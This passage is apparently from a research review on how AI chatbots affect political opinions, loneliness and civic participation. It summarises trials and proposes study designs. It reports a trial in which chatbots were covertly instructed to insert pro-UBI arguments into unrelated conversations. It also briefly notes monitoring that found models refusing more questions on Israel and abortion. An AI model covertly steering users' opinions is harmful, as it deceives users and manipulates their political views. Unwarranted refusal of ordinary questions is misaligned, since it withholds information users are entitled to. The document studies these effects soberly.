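The published figure, a Wald ratio, is 0.068 SD (interval 0.00 to 0.14). It would be too high if hedged mentions of UBI, which do not count here as arguing the assigned side, also changed people's views.

So reaching everyone would only have doubled the effect to 0.07 SD, still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also shorter. In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised UBI, it wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion were proportional to length, one covert conversation would have an effect of about 0.09 SD, which is close to the estimate. This calculation is crude, since many people had more than one such conversation, but it suggests that the covert arguments being short and rare could explain the result, even if people were no more resistant to them than to open ones.

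A smaller test in the same project supports this. In July 2026, before the UBI trial, the researchers secretly instructed participants' chatbots either to present social media as good for mental health or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and by the end of September it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. A covert slant can therefore persuade people who discuss the subject at some length, but the effect faded roughly as fast as in the one-conversation trials.

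### No build-up over the eight weeks

If the effects of covert arguments accumulated, the gap between the groups should have widened during the trial. Each weekly survey included one question about UBI, and the seven estimates of the gap ranged from −0.020 to +0.023 SD. None was distinguishable from zero, and there was no clear trend, even though the share of people reached almost doubled in the last three weeks. A single question is less precise than the three in the final survey, so a very slow rise could have gone undetected.

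The effect on people's opinions was also no larger among those who had more opportunities to hear the arguments. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would have found an opportunity to make the arguments. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third.

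The effect may have faded between conversations, which would explain why repetition did not help. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among everyone who had one in the previous seven days. These people were not a random group, and the researchers did this analysis after seeing the data. But the pattern is what one would expect if a brief argument wears off in days and the next one comes weeks later.

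### The heaviest users

Velez and colleagues report that the covert effect was larger among people who had used the service most before the persuasion began. This is the only randomised evidence so far on whether a chatbot's political influence grows with heavy use, and it is weak. The heaviest users were one of 17 subgroups the researchers had planned to examine, and most differences between subgroups could be due to chance. The effect also appeared larger among people who described their earlier AI use as moderate, which does not fit a simple pattern of influence increasing with use.

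Few participants may have been heavy users by everyday standards. The covert group held 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each. That is eight a week, slightly above the average of six or seven implied by OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT in 2025. Someone who talks to a chatbot ten times a day might hear far more arguments, and closer together. Participants could also keep using other chatbots, so part of their usual use may have continued elsewhere.

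### What users noticed

Even these occasional remarks made people a little more suspicious. The covert group was 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would face a commercial cost if it tried to steer its users, and that a stronger attempt would be easier to detect.

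The evidence for a commercial cost is mixed. People said they were less willing to continue, but their trust in the service did not fall detectably, and they sent only about four fewer messages each over the eight weeks, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers were paying them to use the service, so they may have behaved differently than they would have as ordinary customers. Many users of a commercial chatbot also have years of saved conversations there, which makes leaving harder.

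The researchers also checked whether more forceful replies would be less appealing. They took the opening messages from 437 covert conversations, generated new replies under the open-persuasion instruction, and scored the covert and new replies with a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. Both chatbots were trying to persuade, so this does not show how much users would prefer one that did not argue at all.

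### Could a real company do better or worse?

Some features of the trial probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Politicians from both parties have supported ideas similar to UBI, and Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect in a prominent election or on an issue such as abortion. The payments and suggested topics also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would.

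Other features of the study may have led it to understate the effect a company's chatbot could have. The researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train the underlying model to be more persuasive or let it draw on biased sources. A company would also have more than four weeks to win its users' trust. Participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded than ordinary users.

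A company could also slant its answers on many subjects instead of pushing one policy. Velez and colleagues point out that this would give outside auditors more chances to notice. But it would also remove the main obstacle in their trial, which was that few conversations offered an opening to promote UBI, because the company could slant its answers to whatever political questions people asked. The trial did not test this broader approach.

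The result is strong evidence that a chatbot cannot greatly change people's opinions by inserting arguments into unrelated conversations. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of slanted answers to users' own political questions, because only 0.7% of conversations on the service concerned the midterm elections. The trial also ended more than a month before Election Day, when such questions become much more common.

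The participants were also more politically engaged than the average registered voter. About 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of people on the three states' voter rolls, and 51% were registered Democrats, compared with 39%. Engaged people tend to have firmer opinions, so a less engaged group might have moved more. The published results cover attitudes to UBI, AI and the chatbot, but not turnout, affective polarization or tolerance, so the trial tests steering and provides little evidence on the other claims.

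### Two weeks without AI

Measuring displacement requires a different comparison, between people who use chatbots and similar people who don't. Most people who want to use a chatbot already can, so the practical way to create the second group is to take chatbots away, as the Facebook deactivation trials did with social media. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, with 625 American ChatGPT users. All had used it for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

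The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to two weeks without AI assistants and 319 to a single day without them. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices, including phones. The control group gave up AI for one day so that both groups would have a similar experience of the study and neither would be much more likely to quit.

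Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent purpose, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore tests whether chatbots displace social life when people use them for practical tasks rather than companionship.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, compared with one day |
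|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial ended | 0.16 SD lower |
| In-person contact | 0.18 SD higher |
| Sense of social support | 0.10 SD higher |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 SD higher, not statistically significant |
| Emotional state and general well-being | No significant difference |
| Time spent working | No significant difference |

In daily reports, the group without AI also had more social interactions, and the gap widened over the two weeks. At the end, 41.5% of them described some improvement in their social interactions and 42.3% described little or no change. About 8% said they had turned to other people for something they would otherwise have asked AI, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague, and 9% said they had more free time or fewer distractions. Both would count as displacement, but they might affect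 civic life differently. A conversation with a colleague may expose someone to a different political view, while an extra free hour may be spent with people who already agree with them.

The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not vary with how much time people spent using AI each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more. If so, how long a person has relied on a chatbot may matter more than how many hours a day they use it. But the researchers did not randomise account age or daily use. Long-standing users were early adopters, who may differ from later ones in their jobs, age or social habits. People also estimated their own daily use, which adds error and makes a real difference harder to detect.

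### How far the deactivation result can be trusted

About 86% of people assigned to two weeks without AI completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, who were assigned to one day. This may be because the two-week group stood to earn an $80 bonus for complying and the control group $5.71. If the people who left the control group were mostly sociable and busy, those who stayed would look lonelier, and the estimated benefit of giving up AI would be too large. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the results to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics they had measured.

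Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of those asked to give up AI for two weeks complied fully, compared with 92% of those asked to give it up for a day. Lapses would usually make the measured effect smaller than the effect of stopping completely.

Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks or a day, and all the social outcomes were self-reported. Some may have expected a break from AI to be good for them and answered accordingly. The lack of any change in mood or general well-being is some evidence against this, since people who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported feeling better in general.

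The effect two weeks later is estimated from 442 people. By then the participants could use AI again, but those who had given it up for two weeks said they were using it less than the control group did. ChatGPT records from participants who shared them also showed lower use, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore unclear whether the lower loneliness was a lasting effect of the break or came from continuing to use AI less.

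These outcomes are all social, and Zhao and colleagues did not report on political opinions, voting, volunteering or tolerance. Langenkamp's German estimate implies that the fall in loneliness would change turnout by only about 0.4%, even if the correlation is entirely causal.

In-person contact may matter more for civic life than loneliness does, because it gives others more chances to ask a person to take part. But more contact would not guarantee more participation, since the two did not rise and fall together in the British broadband study. The deactivation trial shows that ordinary chatbot use can replace some human contact, at least over two weeks. We do not yet know whether the lost contact would have led to any civic activity.

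### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Other trials give everyone a chatbot but vary its character. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning it expressed a personality, showed interest in the user and claimed feelings or experiences of its own. They randomly assigned each participant one of five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomised whether the person discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy debates, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

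In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people had got used to the warm versions and partly because they had come to like the cold ones more. Warmth never made the chatbot seem more helpful.

Attachment lasted better than enjoyment. People with warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and were about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more, for example by acting on its advice. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put some people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

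After a month, the warm and cold groups did not differ in emotional health. The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. A month with a warm chatbot therefore did not cause the loneliness that people fear could affect turnout. The trial does not show what would happen after a year, or to people who choose a companion app themselves.

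Half the participants discussed policy with a chatbot nearly every weekday for a month, but the reported outcomes cover well-being, attachment and beliefs about AI, not policy views. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. They also found the chatbot less helpful and ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD. Regularly discussing policy with a chatbot therefore seems to create less dependence than discussing emotional matters, so the people most attached to a chatbot may not be the ones who talk politics with it.

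### Heavier use in a four-week trial

Correlations with heavy use are hard to interpret even inside an experiment, and a trial in which people's use was voluntary shows why. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

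The updated summary of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effect of any of these assignments on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But whatever group they were in, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were more dependent on it.

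Researchers randomly assigned participants a type of chatbot and conversation, but not an amount of use. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is therefore a correlation, as it would be in a survey, and could arise because lonely people tend to turn to chatbots. The groups were also small, so the trial could have missed modest effects of voice or topic.

The deactivation trial suggests that the correlation is at least partly selection. If each extra hour with a chatbot made people lonelier, heavier daily users should have gained the most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no sign that they did. The comparison is imperfect because the two trials recruited different people and measured use differently. The way a chatbot fits into someone's routine could also make them lonelier, even if the number of minutes matters little.

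### Five days with a chatbot that knows you

If memory made chatbots much more influential, trials of unfamiliar chatbots would tell us little about long-term users. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether memory has this effect with 992 people, who discussed a different relationship problem with a chatbot on each of five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, another's received a summary of earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a detailed questionnaire about the person's personality, life events and habits.

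People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness and ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups. After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less inclined to accept its advice than those with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know the user too soon. The gap later narrowed in the questionnaire group. People whose chatbot remembered conversations gradually shared more personal information, though they did not report doing so.

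In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the chatbot's memory also had little effect on attachment or well-being, although people saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend. These experiments and the large UK persuasion trials suggest that personalisation, as researchers have implemented it, matters less than many people feared, but none of them gave a chatbot years of conversations to learn from.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked people how comfortable they were seeking advice from others. After five days of getting advice from AI, people who used the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts than before. Among people whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire, comfort asking friends and experts did not fall. The researchers suggest that this chatbot seems more like a machine and so competes less with people, but they did not test that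 explanation. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the fall in the other two groups could partly reflect answering the same questions twice.

If the fall is real, it could matter for politics, because people who give relationship advice often also give opinions about a school closure or an election. But the trial measured how comfortable people said they were, not whether they stopped asking others for advice. In the three-week trial of agreeable chatbots, people's preference for human advisers also weakened, but the time they spent with other people did not detectably change.

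### AI answers in a newspaper's search

Personalised or AI-written answers could also leave people with fewer facts and stories in common, which would make it harder to discuss public affairs. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial that the *Washington Post* ran on its own search page from 1 October to 7 November 2024. Of 37,561 readers, 26,639 saw ordinary search results and 10,922 also saw an AI answer above them, with links to up to five articles. The researchers defined shared topics as the 14 of 58 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary group. With AI answers, 55% of readers received information on a shared topic, either from the answer or from an article they opened, compared with 37% without, and the average reader received 69% more information on shared topics. Counting only opened articles, the share fell slightly,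 from 36.9% to 35.1%. The gain therefore depends on people reading the AI answers they were shown, which the study did not measure. Two readers can also see the same topic and take opposite views. The result is some evidence against the fear that AI search isolates readers, but it comes from one newspaper's archive, where every answer draws on the same reporting, whereas a general chatbot can draw on many outlets and remember a user's preferences.

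### Where longer and shorter trials disagree

Longer and shorter trials of political persuasion are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. Velez and colleagues' open conversation produced a large immediate effect, as the one-conversation experiments did, and the social media test produced an effect that faded over a similar period. The disagreement is about how often such conversations happen. In Hackenburg and colleagues' large UK trials, participants could leave after two rounds and still receive their basic payment, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds. People seem willing to continue a political argument with a chatbot once it has begun, but in everyday use they seldom start one. A chatbot that starts the argument itself can do so only occasionally without arousing suspicion.

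Short trials are a poorer guide than longer ones to whether people will like a chatbot over time. Kirk and colleagues found that most of a warm chatbot's early advantage disappeared within a month, but people's attachment to it did not. The appeal of an agreeing chatbot could fade too, so people who preferred one after a short conversation might have chosen differently after several weeks.

Some beliefs may also change only with repetition. In Kirk and colleagues' study, after a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people were about 5 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI is actually conscious or has feelings. A separate group who had one conversation showed no such shift. This seems to conflict with the finding that the effects of covert arguments about UBI did not build up. One possible reason is that the relationship-seeking chatbot provided evidence in every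 conversation by talking as though it had feelings, whereas the covert chatbot mentioned UBI a few times in two months. Kirk and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many, and the effect of the single conversation may have worn off by the final survey.

The trials' results differ most on loneliness. Changing a chatbot's warmth, voice or memory for several weeks had little or no detectable effect on loneliness, but taking chatbots away for two weeks reduced it slightly. Both findings could be true if a cold chatbot that answers questions replaces as many small conversations with people as a warm one does, because comparing the two would then show no difference. In that case, making chatbots less like companions would not by itself bring back the conversations people used to have when they needed a recipe, a second opinion or help with a form.

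## Long-term studies that could settle the disputes

The longest of these trials ran for eight weeks, and none recorded whether its participants voted. A longer trial helps only if it also compares the right groups, and the five claims about chatbots need different comparisons. For example, a trial that gives some people an agreeable chatbot and others a blunt one can test hardening but not displacement, because everyone in it still spends time with a chatbot.

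| Claim | Comparison | Main outcomes | Length | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Two chatbots whose answers lean in opposite directions | Opinions on the issues where the answers differ | A year, including an election | The groups move apart and remain apart three months after the trial | The gap stays below 0.05 SD |
| Hardening | An ordinary chatbot, a less agreeable version and no chatbot | Extremity and certainty of opinions, warmth toward each side, tolerance | A year | The ordinary chatbot's users end up more extreme or less tolerant than both other groups | They end up no different, or more moderate |
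| Displacement | Heavy users who stop and heavy users who continue | Time with other people, then memberships, meetings and voting | At least a year, including an election | Those who stop see more people and later do more in public life | Civic activity stays the same, even if contact rises |
| Moderation | An ordinary chatbot and no chatbot | Spread of opinions, warmth toward each side, knowledge of the issues | A year | Left and right both move inward | Neither side moves, or both move outward |
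| Assistance | Non-users with and without free access | Completed applications, letters to officials, turnout | Through one election | The total rises, most of all among people who struggle with official language | The total stays the same and fewer people ask human helpers |

One trial could test whether chatbots harden or moderate people's views, and including a less agreeable version of the chatbot would help show whether agreement was the cause. To test whether chatbots steer people's views without secretly slanting one, researchers could give people free use of one of two existing products whose answers already lean different ways. The products would also differ in other ways, which would make a gap between the groups harder to attribute to the slant.

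The limit of 0.05 SD is a judgement about which effects are too small to matter. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, it is 1.25 points. Someone worried about a close election might reasonably choose a lower limit, which would require a larger trial.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With two equal groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about

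15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)².

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by asking about opinions before the trial starts. Someone who strongly supported a policy in January will probably still support it in June, so the January answers explain much of the variation between people in June. The table shows the number needed in each group, depending on how much of that variation the earlier answers explain.

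| Effect to detect | No earlier answers | They explain 50% | They explain 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 785 | 320 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 3,100 | 1,300 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 6,800 | 2,800 |

The 0.034 SD in the last row and the 79% both come from the trial by Velez and colleagues. The 0.034 SD is the effect of eight weeks of covert arguments. The final survey compared 1,154 people who had received the arguments with 1,412 who had not. Without earlier answers, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.040 SD. The published standard error is 0.018 SD, which implies that the earlier answers and other background information explained about 79% of the variation.

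A year-long trial is unlikely to do as well. Velez and colleagues had six measures of each person's view of universal basic income from the weeks before the covert arguments began. Opinions drift more in a year than in two months, so 50% may be a more realistic assumption.

Even with 79%, the trial was small for the effect it found. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an identical trial would detect it in a two-sided test only about half the time.

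*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* outlines a six-month experiment that would split 600 to 900 people into three groups of at most 300. Groups of 300 can reliably detect an effect of about 0.23 SD, nearly seven times the covert effect of 0.034 SD. If participants' earlier answers explain 79% of the variation, groups of that size can detect 0.10 SD. Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. Without adjusting for earlier answers, a difference between groups of 300 must be at least 0.16 SD to be significant, so any significant estimate of a true 0.034 SD effect would be at least 4.7 times the true size.

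Ruling out an effect of a given size takes more people than detecting one. A meaningful effect could still exist when a result is not statistically significant, so the whole confidence interval has to fall within the chosen limit. If a trial doesn't use participants' earlier answers, it needs about 8,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that an effect is smaller than 0.05 SD when the true effect is zero, compared with 6,300 to detect an effect of 0.05 SD.

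Changes in turnout are even harder to detect. In 2022, 48% of registered voters in the three states where Velez and colleagues recruited cast a ballot. When turnout is near 50%, the SD of whether a person votes is 0.5, so a change of one percentage point is only 0.02 SD. Detecting it takes about 39,000 people in each group. Because past voting predicts future voting, adjusting for it would reduce that number. If past voting explained 30% of the variation (an invented figure), about 27,000 per group would be enough.

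### Paying heavy users to stop

The most direct way to test the effects of heavy use is to pay randomly chosen heavy users to stop. Participants in the two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues accepted $40 a week, which would be $2,080 per person for a year. Payments to the group that stopped would total about $6.5 million in a year-long trial large enough to detect an effect of 0.05 SD on opinions, assuming that participants' earlier answers explain half the variation in their later ones. Detecting a one-percentage-point change in turnout would require about $81 million in payments.

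Recruitment would also be difficult. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to get 625 participants. At the same rate, researchers would have to screen nearly 80,000 people for a trial with 3,100 in each group. Many people who could go without AI for two weeks would refuse to do so for a year for any amount the researchers could afford to pay. The people who depend on chatbots the most are probably the least likely to enrol, although the trial is meant to study them.

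Compliance would be harder to check over a year. The browser extension in the two-week trial could not detect when participants used another company's app on a phone, so the researchers also relied on them to report lapses.

A more realistic version would last for the three months around an election and cost about $520 per person. Researchers could repeat it in several countries and combine the results, as they have with Facebook. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a deactivation trial during the 2022 French presidential election and pools its results with those of earlier trials. In the pooled results, deactivation improved well-being by only 0.05 SD, but the gain was distinguishable from zero.

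Three months may still be too short to detect some effects. In the two-week trial, people who gave up AI felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, but the difference didn't appear until two weeks after the trial ended. Civic habits could take much longer to recover. Someone who left a residents' association three years ago may not rejoin just because they stop using a chatbot, so a deactivation trial could miss a drop in civic involvement that heavy use had caused.

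### Giving chatbots to people who don't use them

About half of American adults do not use chatbots, so researchers can still give some of them free access and help them get started. They can then measure people's opinions and habits before any heavy use begins, which a deactivation trial cannot do. This design is also the best test of the assistance claim, since the people who find official forms hardest may be among those who have never tried a chatbot.

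The main weakness of a trial that offers people free chatbot access is that the offer may change few people's behaviour. Suppose that after a year, half the people with free access use a chatbot regularly, compared with a fifth of the control group, who found one for themselves. If regular use changes an outcome by 0.10 SD, the two groups will differ by only 0.03 SD, because the offer changed the behaviour of only 30 people in 100. The trial then needs about 17,400 people in each group to detect the difference, eleven times as many as if everyone with access used a chatbot and nobody in the control group did.

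A year may also be too short to turn a reluctant beginner into a heavy user, and people who still avoid chatbots may react differently from those who adopted them early. Zhao and colleagues note that non-users are becoming scarcer, which will make trials that recruit them harder each year. Researchers who want to run one should do so soon, or choose countries and age groups where most people don't yet use chatbots.

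### Changing the default settings of a real chatbot

An AI company could randomly vary its chatbot's default behaviour across users. For example, it might make the chatbot less likely to agree with users, or have it add an opposing argument whenever a user states a political opinion. Participants would keep using their own accounts as usual, and the company could include enough people to study voter turnout.

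Facebook has already taken part in experiments of this kind. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a 2020 trial that cut like-minded content by a third for 23,377 users, who also saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. Facebook's 2010 experiment with voting messages measured actual turnout, and Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) describe a repeat during the 2012 presidential election in *Social influence and political mobilization*. Turnout rose significantly again, although such messages usually have smaller effects in important elections, when many other sources are urging people to vote.

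The design cannot show the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one, since every group has one. It is well suited to studying hardening and steering, but not displacement, because a colder chatbot may replace as many conversations with people as a warm one does.

Most users would also never encounter a change that affects only political answers. Earlier calculations suggested that about 12% of users discuss elections with a chatbot in a typical four weeks. An effect of 0.05 SD on those users would average 0.006 SD across all users, and detecting it would take more than 400,000 people in each group. A better method would enrol people when they first ask a political question, and only then assign them a setting at random. The settings could not influence who joined the trial, because everyone would have the same one until then.

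Companies may not want to run such a trial, because a finding that the default makes people less tolerant would embarrass them and a less agreeable version might lose customers. The 2020 Meta studies, in which university researchers had the final say on the analysis, are a partial model. Participants should also consent, particularly if a setting might affect how they vote.

### Following people for many years

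Researchers can survey the same people every year and combine their answers with records of their chatbot use and official voting records, since they cannot pay people to avoid chatbots for ten years. Such a panel study would show whether people's civic habits change after their chatbot use rises, and in what order the changes come. It could run through several elections and follow teenagers from before their first vote, because the Italian television study suggests that exposure in childhood affects civic habits most.

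Evidence from a long-term panel study would be weaker than evidence from a trial, because other things in people's lives can change at the same time as their chatbot use. To help with this, researchers could each year offer free chatbot access to a random part of the panel, or pay a random part to stop using chatbots for a month. Following the panel over the long term would then show whether the effects of these short experiments fade, persist or grow.

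Official voting records avoid the problem of people claiming to have voted when they did not. In the United States, state voter files record whether a registered person voted, though not for whom. The files have gaps. Among those that Velez and colleagues used, South Dakota's did not cover the 2018 and 2020 elections, and California's left gender blank for 76% of people. Voter files also omit people who have never registered, so a panel drawn from them would miss some of the people whom chatbot assistance might bring into politics.

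As a cheaper first step, researchers could check whether participants in the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues voted in November 2026, since the trial recruited from voter files. With 3,160 people, though, they could reliably detect only a difference of about four percentage points or more.

### What to measure

Logs are a more reliable record of chatbot use than memory. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 Americans uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, 140,834 messages in all. The researchers first asked them to rank the ways they used AI for personal questions, such as asking it to make a decision or to help them think one through. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. People tended to overstate how often they asked for help with their own thinking and to understate how often they asked what to think or do. Part of the gap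 between the rankings and the logs may come from participants and the labelling software understanding the categories differently, though nearly all participants accepted the analysis as accurate.

The same histories show why researchers need an early baseline. The number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year, and people asked the chatbot for a judgement or decision in a growing share of their personal questions. Someone who joins a study after three years of use has already undergone much of the change researchers are trying to detect.

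People who agree to share their histories may be unusual. Cheng and colleagues invited 139 eligible people to donate theirs, and 52 finished the study. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) offers some reassurance. Researchers recontacted 767 established ChatGPT users, and the 425 who uploaded more records reported using ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who did not. But all 767 were already willing to take part in such research. The paper also reports that a few participants submit AI-assisted answers to online studies and usually have them approved, which a survey of heavy chatbot users would have to guard against.

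Logs measure how much people use a chatbot, but not whether it has replaced a person, so studies need a separate measure for that. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report one in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, using the four-week trial of 981 ChatGPT users that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human, so they could choose both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

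The shift toward AI depended on what people discussed. Among participants assigned to personal topics, the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and the share choosing a human fell by 10.3, while neither share changed much among those assigned to non-personal topics. Both groups had similar instructions about how much to chat during the month, so measuring only the amount of use would not have revealed this difference.

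The measure still records people's preferences. In a long-term study, researchers could instead ask about behaviour, such as who people last turned to for help with a form, a family problem or a local vote. Short daily surveys, like those Zhao and colleagues used to ask about social contact, would rely less on people's memory.

To measure civic behaviour, researchers should record acts they can observe, such as turnout, completed petitions, messages that reach an official's inbox, submitted benefit applications and attendance at public meetings. To test the claim that chatbots help people with such tasks, they also need to know whether each application or complaint was correct and complete, because a chatbot that doubled the number of complaints would achieve little if half of them were unusable.

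Zhu and colleagues warned that questions about intolerance and democratic norms are prone to ceiling and floor effects, which occur when most people already give the highest or lowest possible answer. If 90% of people already say an opponent should be allowed to speak, a chatbot can't raise that share much. Questions about a group the respondent particularly dislikes should produce more varied answers. Researchers should ask the same questions in every round and record whether people accept an invitation to talk with an opponent.

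### Why a trial cannot randomise a conversation

Researchers can randomly assign people an agreeable chatbot but not an agreeable conversation, because the user and the chatbot produce the conversation together. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, illustrate the problem with a therapist and an internet troll who are each assigned a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange until it becomes polite, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange becomes far nastier.

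In a randomised trial, two people with the same assignment can have opposite conversations, one rude and one polite. The traits that caused the difference probably also affect their political views, so comparing everyone who had a rude conversation with everyone who had a polite one would reintroduce selection bias.

A trial can randomise what Fresh and Shin call a policy, the rules that determine how a chatbot replies to whatever has been said so far, including the chatbot's instructions, training and technical settings. The effect of a policy is the difference between the average outcome if everyone used one chatbot and the average outcome if everyone used another. The table compares this with other effects that people might mean by "the effect of a conversation".

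| Question | What researchers would randomise | Is randomisation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if people use this chatbot instead of that one? | The chatbot's policy | Yes, if the policy stays the same throughout |
| Does it matter how the chatbot opens a conversation? | The opening message | Yes |
| What if the chatbot had given a different reply at this point? | That particular reply | Only at the points where researchers intervene |
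| What does a year of being agreed with do to a person? | Only the policy that makes agreement more likely | No, it takes further assumptions |

Researchers could try to answer the last question, which the hardening claim raises, with the method used earlier for people who never open the chatbot they are offered. Suppose an agreeable version raises the share of replies that agree with the user from 50% to 70% and widens the gap in warmth toward the two parties by 0.04 SD. Dividing 0.04 by the 0.2 increase in agreement suggests that going from no agreement to constant agreement would widen the gap by 0.20 SD.

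That calculation assumes that the agreeable version affects people only by agreeing with them. That version may also be friendlier, write longer replies and keep people talking for longer, and any of these could affect their views. The calculation also assumes that the agreeable version doesn't make any user's conversations less agreeable, which could happen if some users find it cloying and start picking fights.

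Fresh and Shin propose studying single replies by randomising at chosen points within a conversation. Whenever a user states a political opinion, software could decide at random whether the chatbot adds an opposing argument. This would estimate the argument's immediate effect at those points. But over a year, every heavy user would receive a similar mixture of replies with and without opposing arguments, so measuring the accumulated effect would still require assigning different chatbot policies to different people.

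The same reply can also mean different things. Fresh and Shin point out that an expression of sympathy may seem sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a dismissive one. A researcher who counts sympathetic replies would count both the same way.

### Recording the chatbots as well as the people

The measured effect of using a chatbot has a clear meaning only if the chatbot stays the same during the study, but companies update their chatbots often. Velez and colleagues controlled such changes by building their own service. They named the two models behind it, published the hidden instructions and did not edit those instructions after the persuasion began. Researchers who study a commercial chatbot for several years will not have this control.

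Metaxa and Engler (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, explain why occasional audits are not enough. Answers vary at random and change when companies alter a model, sometimes without announcing it. They often disappear when the user closes the page. Models usually run inside larger products whose filters and search tools affect the answers, and a growing number of products tailor answers to each user. If nobody recorded how a chatbot answered a question last year, researchers cannot find out now what it would have said.

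Metaxa's project, AI Watchman, automatically asks AI models about hundreds of social topics every week. In August 2025, amid the attacks on Gaza, its results indicated that GPT-4.1 might have begun refusing more questions about Israel. A month later, as Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, then returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that these patterns do not prove what caused the changes.

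A change like this could mislead researchers running a panel study. If a chatbot became more cautious about abortion in the same month that its users' opinions shifted, researchers without a record of the chatbot's answers might attribute the shift to something else, such as the news. They might also average results from two years in which a chatbot behaved quite differently, and the average would describe neither year.

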